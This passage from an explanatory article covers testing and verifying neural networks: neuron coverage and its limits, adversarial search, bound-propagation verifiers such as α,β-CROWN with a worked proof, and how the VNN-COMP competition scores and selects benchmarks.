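These three programs are no longer current, but image generators have since become part of the standard benchmarks. One benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 has a generator that draws the view from a car with another vehicle at a chosen distance ahead. Its inputs are the distance and four noise values that control the rest of the scene, so a search varies five numbers instead of thousands of pixels. The networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters, and the benchmark contains 21 queries.

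SobolBox, one of the tools in this benchmark, needs no access to a network's weights. Ladner and colleagues say it spreads trial points evenly through the input region, selects the points with the most extreme outputs, and runs optimisers from there. Such a method also works when a supplier lets customers run a network but not inspect it.

### Neuron coverage as a measure of thoroughness

A tester who has found some failures still has to decide when to stop. To measure how thorough a set of tests is, Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test input. They meant it to replace statement coverage, which reaches 100% after a single image. With a threshold of 0.75, ten random inputs activated at most 33.1% of the neurons in any of their 15 networks, and at most 1.5% in the three ImageNet networks.

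Neuron coverage reflects some differences between inputs. In a digit classifier with 268 neurons, each image activated about 84. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, while images of different digits shared 46. Tian and colleagues argue from similar evidence that coverage tracks the variety of a driving network's behaviour. They found correlations between coverage and steering angle of 0.78 for Epoch but only −0.10 for Chauffeur and −0.11 for Rambo. All three were statistically significant, but the last two are too weak to be very useful as a guide.

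A network can still fail after tests reach full coverage. In the small two-input network, the input (1, 0) makes all four ReLU units positive, so with a threshold of zero, one test achieves full coverage. But local robustness fails at (−1, 0), where every unit is off. Coverage measures only whether each neuron has been on in at least one test, whereas a failure may depend on which neurons are on together, or on none being on.

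Later researchers made the measure finer. Ma and colleagues proposed a set of measures called *DeepGauge*. One divides each neuron's range of outputs in training into k sections and counts how many sections the tests reach (*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, 2022). Another counts outputs beyond that range. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes a third kind, which checks whether a change of sign in one neuron independently changes the sign of a neuron in the next layer. Usman, Sun and colleagues built a tool that computes six such measures and tried it on digit classifiers and a network for guiding aircraft along taxiways (*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, 2022).

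From 2019 on, several studies compared these measures with actual failures. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) examined whether models with higher coverage are more robust. According to *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022), that study found that high coverage did not imply robustness and that retraining that raised coverage did not necessarily help, although the coverage measures correlated with one another. The 2022 paper also reports that Li and colleagues found no correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of misclassified natural images in it. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that taking coverage into account led to fewer failing inputs.

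DeepXplore's own results had already suggested this. In three runs on handwritten digits, switching on the coverage term reduced the number of disagreements from 871 to 776, from 789 to 680 and from 734 to 658. Pei and colleagues argued that a raw count is a bad measure, because many disagreements can come from one fault, and that coverage made the failures more diverse. Their objection to counting is reasonable, but they measured diversity as the total change in pixel values from the starting image, and their search in this experiment could alter only the lighting. A higher figure therefore meant that the images had brightened or darkened more, which is weak evidence of different faults.

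*A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) cites work that attributes the errors found by coverage-guided tools to their adversarial search rather than to coverage. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) raises a problem that finer coverage measures would not solve. Neurons respond to features that the network learned in training, so a test set with high coverage may have the same gaps as the training set. If no training scan showed a metal implant, the network may have no neuron for implants, and a test set without implants could still reach 100% coverage.

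Some researchers still defend coverage, and *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) repeats the analogy with statement coverage in ordinary software. The analogy is weaker than it looks because a fault in a statement cannot show up until the statement runs, whereas a neuron that is harmless on one image can contribute to a wrong answer on another. The evidence better supports the more modest claim that coverage can prompt testers to try more varied images. Starting from 100 photographs, DeepTest's guided combinations of changes raised coverage in Chauffeur's image-processing network from 46% to 88%. Official guidance on testing AI systems, the 2020 technical report ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, also lists coverage among its measures. However, the studies count against citing high coverage as evidence of safety.

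One alternative is surprise adequacy, which Kim and colleagues based on the idea that good tests should be surprising compared with the training data. One version estimates how likely an input is under the training data and favours unlikely ones. This is close to the definition of a corner case that Schmidt and colleagues proposed, and has the same weakness, since a network may handle an unlikely input correctly. The VNN-COMP search tools PGD and SobolBox look directly for a violation, without needing to count neurons.

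### What a failed search shows

To check whether a search that found no failures missed any, researchers need networks with failures in known places. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built such networks in *SoundnessBench* to test verifiers.

For each of 26 small networks, the researchers chose ten regions and placed one counterexample near the edge of each, with a random wrong label. They then trained the network towards two conflicting goals. The first was to give the wrong label at the chosen point, but only by a small margin, because a large margin would have made the point easier to find. For the second, they ran PGD repeatedly and trained the network to answer correctly on the inputs it produced. Each round also reused the inputs from up to 300 recent rounds so that the network would not forget earlier corrections.

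Zhou and colleagues then attacked every region with PGD, using 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and with AutoAttack, which combines several methods. The attacks found counterexamples in 54 of the 260 regions and missed them in the other 206. In one of the networks, each region extended 0.5 in every direction, and the planted counterexamples lay on average only 0.00026 from an input that the network classified correctly, so a search can test inputs very close to a counterexample and get only correct answers.

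The figure of 206 out of 260 shows that a long search with standard attacks can miss a failure even when the input has only 25 values, and a medical scan has far more. It doesn't estimate how often PGD misses failures in ordinary networks, because Zhou and colleagues trained these networks to defeat PGD. Searching also takes longer on larger networks. A thousand starts of 5,000 steps require 5 million gradient calculations, and in 2017 Pei and colleagues needed about 120 milliseconds to compute the prediction and gradients for one image in a large photograph classifier. At that speed, searching one region would take about a week, although newer hardware and batching images would shorten this considerably.

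Changing the method sometimes helps more than extending the search. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won VNN-COMP in 2025 and 2026, can divide an input region into smaller pieces and examine each. With this setting it found, on average, 65% of the hidden counterexamples in one family of networks, but none in another family, the vision transformers. (The benchmark also exposed verifiers that declared some of these regions safe, which a later section covers.)

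If n independent random points in a region all pass, the 3/n rule from the first section bounds the share of the region that fails. PGD gives no such statistical bound, because each of its points depends on the one before. SobolBox reports that a property holds when the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. Ladner and colleagues label these answers high-confidence but unsound, since the true range may be wider than the range it found.

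A search that finds no failures is still some evidence of safety, and a developer can estimate how strong that evidence is by running the same search on networks with known failures of a similar kind. For example, if a search regularly finds planted fog failures, then finding none in a new network is stronger evidence of safety in fog than the same result from an untested search. This test may not show how well the search finds failures unlike the planted ones.

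### Checking the failures that a search finds

A counterexample proves that the network violates the property as written. An engineer still has to check that the computation is right and that the network's answer is a mistake.

Computers round their arithmetic, so when an output is very close to the limit, one program may find a violation where another doesn't. VNN-COMP 2026 therefore reruns each counterexample with one fixed version of the software, and requires the input to lie exactly inside the region. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't use the result to overrule another tool's proof. Outright bugs also occur, such as a late error that made a tool called Agate submit invalid counterexamples and contributed to its last place.

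Tian and colleagues inspected all 6,339 failures they had reported and judged 130 to be false alarms, though they acknowledged that such judgements are subjective. Some of the false alarms came from shifting or slanting the picture, which can change where the road leads and therefore the correct steering angle, as can rotating it by 30 degrees. To avoid counting such cases, they left out any single change that raised the network's average error too far above its error on unaltered images. This filter can also exclude real failures. If a network failed badly on almost every blurred image, its average error would rise and DeepTest would leave blur out of the count.

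The false alarm rate of about 2% is also valid only if the synthetic weather is a fair test. Zhang and colleagues argue that when images are unrealistic, nobody can tell whether the network or the test is at fault for an error. To show that their generated frames are realistic, they compare them visually with frames from the videos. A stronger check would be to photograph the same stretch of road in real rain and see whether the network makes the same error.

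Engineers can add confirmed failures to the training data. When Tian and colleagues retrained Epoch with two-thirds of their fog and rain images, its mean squared error on the remaining third fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. The training and test images used the same artificial effects, so the improvement may not carry over fully to real weather.

DeepTest and DeepRoad test steering angles on recorded images, and no car moves in response, so they don't measure how severe an error is. A wrong angle on one frame may matter little if the network corrects it on the next, whereas a smaller error that persists can take the car off the road. To find out which errors lead to a crash, engineers have to run the network in a closed loop, usually in a driving simulator, so that each steering command changes the next image.

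## How does a verifier prove that a region contains no failure?

A verifier proves a property by calculating limits on the network's output that hold for every input in the region. If even the worst output within those limits satisfies the property, the region contains no failure. Limits that are quick to calculate are usually too loose to show whether the property holds, so much of the research on verification is about tightening them with a reasonable amount of computation.

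### A proof worked by hand

A network with two inputs and two ReLU units is enough to show the main steps. The inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and the network computes:

- z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂
- y = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂)

The sums are the same as in the first section's network, but here z₁ and z₂ stand for the values before the ReLU. The property is that y ≤ 2.5 for every input in the region.

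The simplest method tracks an interval for each number. Each sum lies between −2 and 2, so each ReLU returns something between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. That bound is too loose to prove that y never exceeds 2.5, but no input has yet given an output above 2.5 either, so the verdict is "unknown".

The limit of 4 is too high because it assumes that both sums can reach 2 together. In fact z₁ reaches 2 only at the input (1, 1), where z₂ is 0. To keep track of this link, the verifier replaces each ReLU with a straight line that never falls below it. The line 0.5z + 1 meets the ReLU at z = −2 and z = 2 and lies above it in between. Adding the two lines gives

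y ≤ (0.5z₁ + 1) + (0.5z₂ + 1) = 0.5(z₁ + z₂) + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The limit has dropped from 4 to 3, but the verdict is still "unknown". The verifier now splits the problem according to whether the first ReLU is off or on:

- If z₁ ≤ 0, the first ReLU returns 0. Then y = ReLU(z₂), which is at most 2.
- If z₁ ≥ 0, the first ReLU returns z₁ itself. With the line still in place for the second, y ≤ z₁ + 0.5z₂ + 1 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, which can reach 3. This case needs another split:
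  - If z₂ ≥ 0, then y = z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, which is at most 2.
  - If z₂ ≤ 0, then y = z₁, which is at most 2.

Every input belongs to at least one of the three final cases, and y is at most 2 in each, so the property y ≤ 2.5 holds.

If the property were y ≤ 1.5, the same splits would lead to a counterexample. When both units are on, y equals 2x₁, which is largest at x₁ = 1. The input (1, 0) belongs to this case, and running the network on it gives 1 + 1 = 2, above the 1.5 limit. The verifier would return "violated" along with (1, 0).

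### Intervals and lines in larger networks

The same steps work for any number of layers. For intervals, let l and u be the lists of lower and upper limits on the numbers entering a layer with weights W and constants b. Let W⁺ be a copy of W with zeros in place of the negative weights, and W⁻ a copy with zeros in place of the positive ones. The layer's sums then lie between

W⁺l + W⁻u + b and W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

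The second expression pairs W⁻ with the lower limits because a negative weight makes the sum largest when the input is lowest. For z₂ = x₁ − x₂, it gives an upper limit of 1 − (−1) = 2. The ReLU replaces any negative limit with 0, and the verifier repeats the calculation for the next layer.

This takes little computation, but the excess grows from layer to layer. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) illustrates the problem with the same two sums. If a later layer adds z₁ and z₂, the true result is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic treats the two sums as independent and returns −4 to 4, twice the true width.

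CROWN, the method behind the verifier α,β-CROWN, uses lines. If a unit's limits satisfy l < 0 < u, the unit is unstable, meaning that it may be on for some inputs and off for others. Its output then lies between two lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper line is 0.5z + 1, as in the example. A stable unit needs no approximation, because it returns its input unchanged if l ≥ 0 and returns 0 if u ≤ 0. For an unstable unit, the gap between the upper line and the ReLU is widest at z = 0, where it equals −ul/(u − l). A larger ε makes a proof harder because more units become unstable and the gap at each one widens.

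CROWN starts at the output and works backwards. It replaces each ReLU with a line and each sum with the weighted numbers that went into it, until only the original inputs remain. The result is an expression a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + c that is never below the true output. Over a box with centre x̂ and half-width ε, its largest value is

a · x̂ + ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …) + c.

For x₁ + 2 this gives 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. The x₂ terms still cancel because the lines are functions of the inputs, whereas intervals consist of only the two endpoints.

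When a later layer gives a unit a negative weight, the upper limit depends on the unit's lower line, and the slope α of that line can change the limit a lot. If the output were ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂), a slope of 1 for the second unit would give an upper limit of 3, but any slope between 0 and 0.5 would give 2, the true maximum. α-CROWN starts with some slope for each unstable unit and improves them all by gradient steps, much as training improves weights. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid limit, so the verifier can stop adjusting at any point without risking a false proof.

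### Bounding several neurons together

Adjusting α cannot help with the property y ≤ 2.5, because only the upper lines matter there and each is already the best line for its unit alone. A joint limit on both units does better. ReLU(z) equals (z + |z|)/2, and |z₁| + |z₂| never exceeds 2 anywhere in the region, so

ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) = 0.5(z₁ + z₂) + 0.5(|z₁| + |z₂|) ≤ x₁ + 1 ≤ 2.

This proves the property without splitting. Real networks are difficult because they have many groups of neurons to consider, and finding a good limit for each takes a lot of work.

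Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, calculate joint limits for only two or three neurons in a single layer. Their program picks the neurons for which separate lines seem to lose the most precision. The group needs to stay small because the number of combinations their scheme considers rises from 4 for two neurons to 20 for three and 72 for four. They added the method to Marabou, an established verifier, and ran it on 344 local robustness queries for small networks that read handwritten digits, with a time limit of just under four hours per query.

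| First round of bounds | Queries solved | Average time per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| Separate lines | 202 | 751 s |
| Joint limits for a few neurons | 301 | 619 s |
| Joint limits for nearly all neurons | 94 | 4,622 s |

The averages cover different sets of queries, so the number solved is the better comparison. Marabou without joint limits was often faster on easy queries, where the extra work is unnecessary. On one network, the method that uses the most computation solved all 36 queries while the partial one solved 29, so a few well-chosen neurons aren't always enough.

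### Branch and bound

Researchers call the splitting procedure branch and bound. The verifier keeps a list of open cases, which at first contains only the original problem. It takes a case from the list and calculates bounds for it using the on/off decisions made so far. If the bounds prove the property, it closes the case. Otherwise it picks an unstable neuron and adds two new cases to the list, one with the neuron on and one with it off. When the list is empty, the property holds.

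This procedure eventually reaches an answer. Once a case fixes every unstable neuron, each ReLU either passes its input on or returns zero, so the network is an ordinary linear function for the inputs in that case. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising a linear function under linear constraints, can find its exact maximum. Either the maximum meets the condition, or the input that produces it is a counterexample. Branch and bound is therefore complete, assuming exact arithmetic and unlimited time. (Real verifiers round their numbers, which a later section covers.)

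A decision such as "the first neuron is on" also rules out some inputs, and the bounds are too loose if the verifier ignores this. Suppose it needs a lower limit on y in the case where both neurons are on. There y = 2x₁, and the box as a whole allows x₁ = −1, which gives −2. But no input with x₁ = −1 turns both neurons on. β-CROWN includes the decisions by subtracting multiples of z₁ and z₂. Both are at least zero in this case, so subtracting them can only lower the right-hand side, and the limit remains valid:

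y ≥ 2x₁ − β₁z₁ − β₂z₂, for any β₁, β₂ ≥ 0.

With β₁ = β₂ = 1, the right-hand side is 2x₁ − (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 0, so the limit rises from −2 to 0. β-CROWN uses gradient steps to find good values for the multipliers and the slopes α together. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain, this avoids solving a separate linear program for each case, so a graphics processor can calculate bounds for thousands of cases in parallel.

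### Splitting the inputs and discarding what is settled

For networks with few inputs, the verifier can split the input region into pieces instead. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes the simplest rule, which is to halve the box along its longest side, and another way of choosing the side that usually works better. The limit for the whole region is the worst limit among the pieces.

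In the worked example, cutting the box at x₁ = 0 gives a limit of about 1.33 for the left half and 2.67 for the right half. Cutting the right half again at x₁ = 0.5 gives 1.8 and 2.4, so three pieces are enough for the proof. The lines fit better in each piece because z₁ and z₂ have narrower ranges there. Cutting the box doesn't suit images, because halving the range of each of the 2,700 pixel values in the road-sign network from the second section would produce 2²⁷⁰⁰ boxes. Verifiers usually split neurons in such networks instead.

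Much of this cutting repeats work the first calculation has already done. The limit y ≤ x₁ + 2 proves the property for every input with x₁ ≤ 0.5, so the verifier only has to check the strip between 0.5 and 1. In that strip both sums lie between −0.5 and 2, so the upper line becomes 0.8z + 0.4, and y ≤ 1.6x₁ + 0.8 ≤ 2.4. The verifier can therefore finish without splitting if it discards the inputs it has already settled.

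In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) built this step into α,β-CROWN. Their "relaxed" version shrinks the box to the smallest one that contains all the unsettled inputs. The "complete" version uses the exact cut, which can run diagonally through the box, to tighten the limits on individual neurons. Both also work when the verifier splits neurons, because assuming a neuron is on implies an inequality on the inputs. The table gives the number of cases and the total time for properties that the verifier proved by splitting inputs.

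| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu aircraft networks | 7.15 million, 281 s | 2.56 million, 150 s | 1.53 million, 169 s |
| Stability of a controller | 142.3 million, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| Networks inside computer systems | 4.44 million, 1,581 s | 2.30 million, 1,166 s | 2.14 million, 2,846 s |

The times without clipping come from the 2024 competition, so different hardware may explain part of the speed-up. The drop in the number of cases is better evidence for the method, but fewer cases don't always mean less time. In the last row, complete clipping halved the number of cases but took almost twice as long, because it does more work on each one.

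Clipping matters most for proofs that would otherwise not finish. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues also tried to prove that a neural controller keeps a simulated drone stable over a large range of positions and speeds. α,β-CROWN failed to finish within three days, either without clipping or with relaxed clipping. With complete clipping, it finished in 29 hours after working through about 1.5 billion cases.

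### Choosing which neuron to split

In the worked example, either neuron would have been an equally good first split. In a network with hundreds of unstable neurons, a bad first choice wastes computation because the verifier then has to do nearly the same work in both halves. The standard rule in α,β-CROWN is to shortlist neurons with a quick score, try splitting each one, and keep the split that improves the bounds most.

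Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, try splits two levels deep, but only near the top of the search, where a choice affects the most cases. Their version for Marabou counts how many other neurons become stable in each branch. If a neurons become stable in one branch and b in the other, the split scores

ab/(a + b + 1).

A split that stabilises nine neurons on one side and one on the other scores 0.8, while one that stabilises five on each side scores 2.3. Balanced splits score higher because the verifier has to prove both branches safe, and an easy branch is of little help if the other is as hard as the original problem. The trial splits can also spare the verifier later work. If a neuron is on in both branches, it is on for every input, so the verifier never has to split it.

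On a benchmark of 235 queries about large regions of the input space, Marabou solved 47 with lookahead and 30 without. The gain was sensitive to one lookahead setting. When Davis and colleagues changed it from 5 to either 4 or 6, the count fell to 36. On digit classifiers, lookahead made little difference and sometimes hurt. In α,β-CROWN, it made the proofs that needed branching about 15% to 24% faster on average, depending on the network, but solved only two more queries across six benchmarks. Lookahead helps on long searches. It cut Marabou's time on one hard query from 538 seconds to 66, but raised it on an easy one from 0.2 seconds to 2.5.

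A verifier can also save time by not calculating bounds after every split. As it fixes more neurons along one path, the bounds usually improve until the proof succeeds. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that fixes several neurons at once and doubles the number until the proof succeeds. It then steps back to find the smallest number that would have been enough, because a case with fewer decisions covers more inputs. A second version predicts that number from how fast the bounds are improving. Across 500 problems on five networks, the method reduced average time by 17% to 30%. It relies on steady improvement, which isn't guaranteed when the verifier also adjusts slopes. On one digit classifier, the bounds improved without a setback on only 72% of the paths.

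### Why some proofs take exponentially long

Each unstable neuron can double the number of cases, so k of them can produce up to 2ᵏ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Tight bounds settle most cases early, but no known method avoids this growth on every network. In the 2017 paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex, Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a property is NP-complete. A proposed violation is therefore quick to check, but a fast method for finding violations in every network would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

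The proof translates a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, this clause fails only when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0. The unit ReLU(b − a − c) returns 1 for that combination and 0 for every other combination of zeros and ones. A network with one such unit per clause can count the failed clauses.

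The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which are neither true nor false. The network therefore needs a second output, the sum of ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all variables x. Each term is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so the sum is zero only when every variable is 0 or 1. The formula has a solution exactly when some input makes both outputs zero, so a verifier that could always determine quickly whether such an input exists would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

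VNN-COMP has a benchmark of this type, with 100 networks built from random formulas of up to 100 variables. Half of the formulas have a solution. According to Kaulen and colleagues, three tools in the 2025 competition solved all 100 queries, so NP-completeness doesn't make every such network hard to verify. The tool PyRAT found all 50 counterexamples but completed only 9 of the 50 proofs, which require ruling out every case instead of finding one counterexample.

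The count of 2ᵏ also includes combinations that cannot occur. In the strip where x₁ is above 0.5, z₁ + z₂ is above 1, so the two neurons can't both be off. Far fewer combinations can occur when the network has few inputs. Fifty neurons in a first layer have 2⁵⁰ on/off combinations, about 10¹⁵, but with five inputs at most 2.4 million of them can occur. This is one reason networks with a handful of inputs are much easier to verify than networks that take images as input.

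### Solvers from logic and optimisation

Reluplex is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that combines logical search with arithmetic. To search for a counterexample, it first ignores the ReLUs and finds numbers that satisfy all the linear equations and limits. Some of these numbers will violate a ReLU's rule, for example by pairing an input of −1 with an output of 0.5. Reluplex repairs such pairs one at a time and splits a neuron into separate "on" and "off" cases only when repairs to it keep failing, which can leave many neurons unsplit.

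Marabou came out of the same line of research. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, its second version adds up how far the current values violate each ReLU constraint and tries to reduce that total to zero. If it succeeds, the values describe a real run of the network and are therefore a counterexample. Otherwise, Marabou splits the problem and tries again.

Mixed-integer programming passes the whole problem to a general optimisation program such as Gurobi. Each unstable neuron gets a variable δ that must be 0 (off) or 1 (on), and its output h has to satisfy

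h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ uδ and h ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

These inequalities force h to equal z when δ = 1 and to equal 0 when δ = 0. In the worked example, the largest possible h₁ + h₂ is then exactly 2. If the solver lets δ take fractional values, the inequalities reduce to the same upper line that CROWN uses, and the maximum is 3 again. The solver uses this easier version to compute bounds while it branches on δ. Narrow limits l and u make the easier version more accurate, so α,β-CROWN calculates them with α-CROWN before it passes a smaller network to the solver.

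### Following the whole set of outputs

A different approach calculates the set of all outputs the network can produce for inputs in the region, then checks whether any of them breaks the condition. Verifiers need a compact way to describe such sets. A star set consists of a centre c, some directions v₁, v₂, …, and linear limits on how far to move along each:

c + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, with linear constraints on a₁, a₂, …

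The input box in the worked example has its centre at (0, 0) and directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), with both coefficients between −1 and 1. The first layer changes the directions to (1, 1) and (1, −1) and leaves the constraints unchanged. In general, a layer of weights only moves the centre and changes the directions, so this step is exact and takes little computation.

At an unstable ReLU the set bends, and the verifier can either split the star in two or keep a single star that is slightly too large. Splitting adds one constraint to each part and keeps the result exact, but it may double the number of stars each time. In *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*, Tran, Bak and colleagues (2020) show both options for max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have the values 4 + a and 3, where a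 lies between −2 and 2. The exact method splits the star at a = −1, where the two pixels are equal. The approximate method adds a new variable b for the maximum, with b ≥ 4 + a, b ≥ 3 and b ≤ 6.

Even finding which pixels can be the largest is slow. Tran and colleagues estimate that calculating exact ranges for one layer of 224 by 224 pixels and 32 channels would take about ten hours if each linear program took a hundredth of a second. Their tool, NNV, first uses rough ranges to rule out most pixels, then solves linear programs only for the rest. When a property fails, the exact method can return the complete set of counterexamples in the region rather than just one. That would help an engineer tell an isolated failure from one that covers much of the region.

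The verifier nnenum also uses star sets, and it switches between coarse and exact descriptions depending on how hard a case is. CORA and PyRAT use zonotopes, which are star sets whose coefficients each vary independently within a fixed range. Zonotopes are faster to process than general star sets but less precise.

### Learning from dead ends

Branch and bound can check the same impossible combination many times. Suppose a verifier finds that no violation can occur while neuron 3 is on and neuron 7 is off. This remains true whatever the other neurons do, but a simple search may check it again in thousands of other cases. Programs that solve 3-SAT have long avoided such repetition by recording each impossible combination as a new clause, in this case "neuron 3 is off or neuron 7 is on". If the search later turns neuron 3 on, the clause implies that neuron 7 must be on. NeuralSAT applies this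 technique, called conflict-driven clause learning, to neural networks and combines it with bound calculations.

Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, keep these clauses from one query to the next. An engineer who wants the largest safe ε around a scan has to query the same network many times with different values of ε. If a combination of neurons cannot lead to a violation at ε = 3/255, it can't at 2/255 either, because the smaller region lies inside the larger one. Clauses learned on a smaller region can't be reused on a larger one, because the larger region contains inputs that the first query didn't cover. In Marabou, reusing clauses made such series of queries up to 1.9 times faster.

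Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools in VNN-COMP seem to be converging on linear bounds combined with branch and bound, run on graphics processors. NeuralSAT, which came second in 2025, adds clause learning to a similar core. SMT and integer-programming solvers usually analyze each case in more detail but work through far fewer cases per second.

### From days to two minutes on the aircraft networks

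The best record of progress comes from ACAS Xu, the aircraft networks described in the second section. Each of the 45 networks has 300 ReLU units in six layers and five possible pieces of advice. Researchers have checked the same ten properties since the Reluplex paper. Four apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 queries.

The first published times ranged from seconds to days, and some queries never finished. In 2025 Kaulen and colleagues allowed 116 seconds per query. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum, each solved all 186 queries within that limit, proving 139 properties and finding 47 violated. Faster computers explain some of the improvement, but nnenum ran on ordinary processors without a graphics card, so better algorithms must account for much of it.

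These results are weaker evidence about networks that process scans or camera images. ACAS Xu has only five inputs, so a verifier can cut the input region into small boxes, and its 300 neurons are few enough that memory is not a constraint. An image classifier may have thousands of inputs and millions of weights, so the verifier can run out of memory as well as time.

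## How large a network can be verified?

A network's size can mean its number of parameters (the weights and constants set in training) or its number of neurons. The difficulty of a proof also depends on the input region, which is defined by how many input values may change and by how much (the perturbation size ε). A claim that a verifier handles networks of a certain size is hard to interpret without all four numbers.

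### Parameters, neurons, inputs and ε

VGG-16, an image classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, has 138 million parameters. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) counts 13.6 million neurons in the network. One layer near the end contains 103 million of the parameters but only 4,096 neurons. The first layer has 1,792 parameters and 3.2 million neurons, because it applies the same 64 small filters at every position in the image. More parameters mean more multiplications for a verifier, but each extra unstable neuron can double the number of cases it has to check. The number of neurons is therefore usually a better guide to difficulty than the number of parameters.

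VGG-16, with 138 million parameters, is the largest network in VNN-COMP. Its 18 queries range from changes to a single pixel to changes in all 150,528 input values. Changing one pixel can affect at most 576 neurons in the first layer (64 filters at nine positions). The other neurons in that layer keep their values from the original image, so the verifier doesn't need to approximate them. The effect spreads in later layers, but the region is still far smaller than if every pixel varied.

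The competition's vision transformers have about 2,000 times fewer parameters, but their queries let every input value change by up to 1/255. The table compares several benchmarks using figures from Ladner and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values that vary |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu aircraft networks | 13,000 | 5 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 |
| Generated views from a car | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
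| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 photograph classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | one pixel to all 150,528 values |

The lattice networks look enormous, but many of their weights are zero and a verifier can cut their two-dimensional input region into small squares.

Even two networks that compute the same function can differ in difficulty. A benchmark called Relusplitter rewrites networks from earlier competitions so that their outputs stay the same but more of their neurons are unstable. Suppose a value z always lies between 0 and 2 in the region, so its ReLU is stable. A program can replace z with

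ReLU(z − 1) − ReLU(1 − z) + 1,

which always equals z but contains two unstable units. The network behaves exactly as before, and the proof is harder.

### How VNN-COMP keeps score

Each competition query consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The rules cap the sum of the time limits in each benchmark at six hours. That allows 20 minutes for each VGG-16 query and 100 seconds for each of the 200 transformer queries. The organisers run all tools on rented computers of equal cost, and ten of the 13 tools in 2026 used a computer with a 24-gigabyte graphics card.

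A proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. Timeouts and "unknown" answers earn nothing, and speed earns no bonus. The organisers then rescale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100. A tool that solves only 10 of 200 queries still gets 100 if no other tool does better, so the final score doesn't show how many queries remain unsolved.

The tools' developers vote on the benchmarks. Those that at least half of the participants support form the regular track, and the others go into an extended track. α,β-CROWN won in 2025. It solved 2,575 regular-track queries and answered "holds" for 1,493 of them. These totals are weak evidence about large networks, because 1,080 of the track's queries concerned sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters.

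The competition of July 2026 had 3,618 queries on 553 networks. α,β-CROWN won again, followed by Vibecheck and PyRAT, while NeuralSAT fell from second place to fourth. A team at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, a new entry, in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. Vibecheck combines many of the methods from the previous section, including zonotopes, star sets, integer programming, and branch and bound on a graphics processor.

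### How the choice of queries changes the results

Benchmark designers often remove easy queries before the competition. For the vision transformers, the designers ran PGD from 1,000 starting points on each image and discarded the images where it found a counterexample. They also discarded images that a simple CROWN-like method could verify. They then picked 100 of the remaining images at random for each network.

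The solve rate is hard to interpret when a benchmark leaves out images that PGD or CROWN can already settle. Suppose PGD finds counterexamples for 300 of 1,000 images and CROWN proves that 500 of the others have none. If a verifier then solves 30% of the remaining 200, its published rate is 30%, although the three methods together have settled 860 of the 1,000 images. The published rate is useful for comparing verifiers on hard cases, but it doesn't estimate the share of ordinary images a developer could get an answer for.

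Benchmarks are also hard to compare because their designers filter queries differently. The CIFAR-100 benchmark's designers removed the easy proofs but kept some images with known counterexamples, about 18% of the total, to catch verifiers that wrongly report "holds". The electricity-grid benchmark's designers adjusted the perturbation size and the permitted error according to whether PGD could easily find a violation. One benchmark may therefore have a higher solve rate than another because of how its queries were selected.

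### Errors that grow with depth

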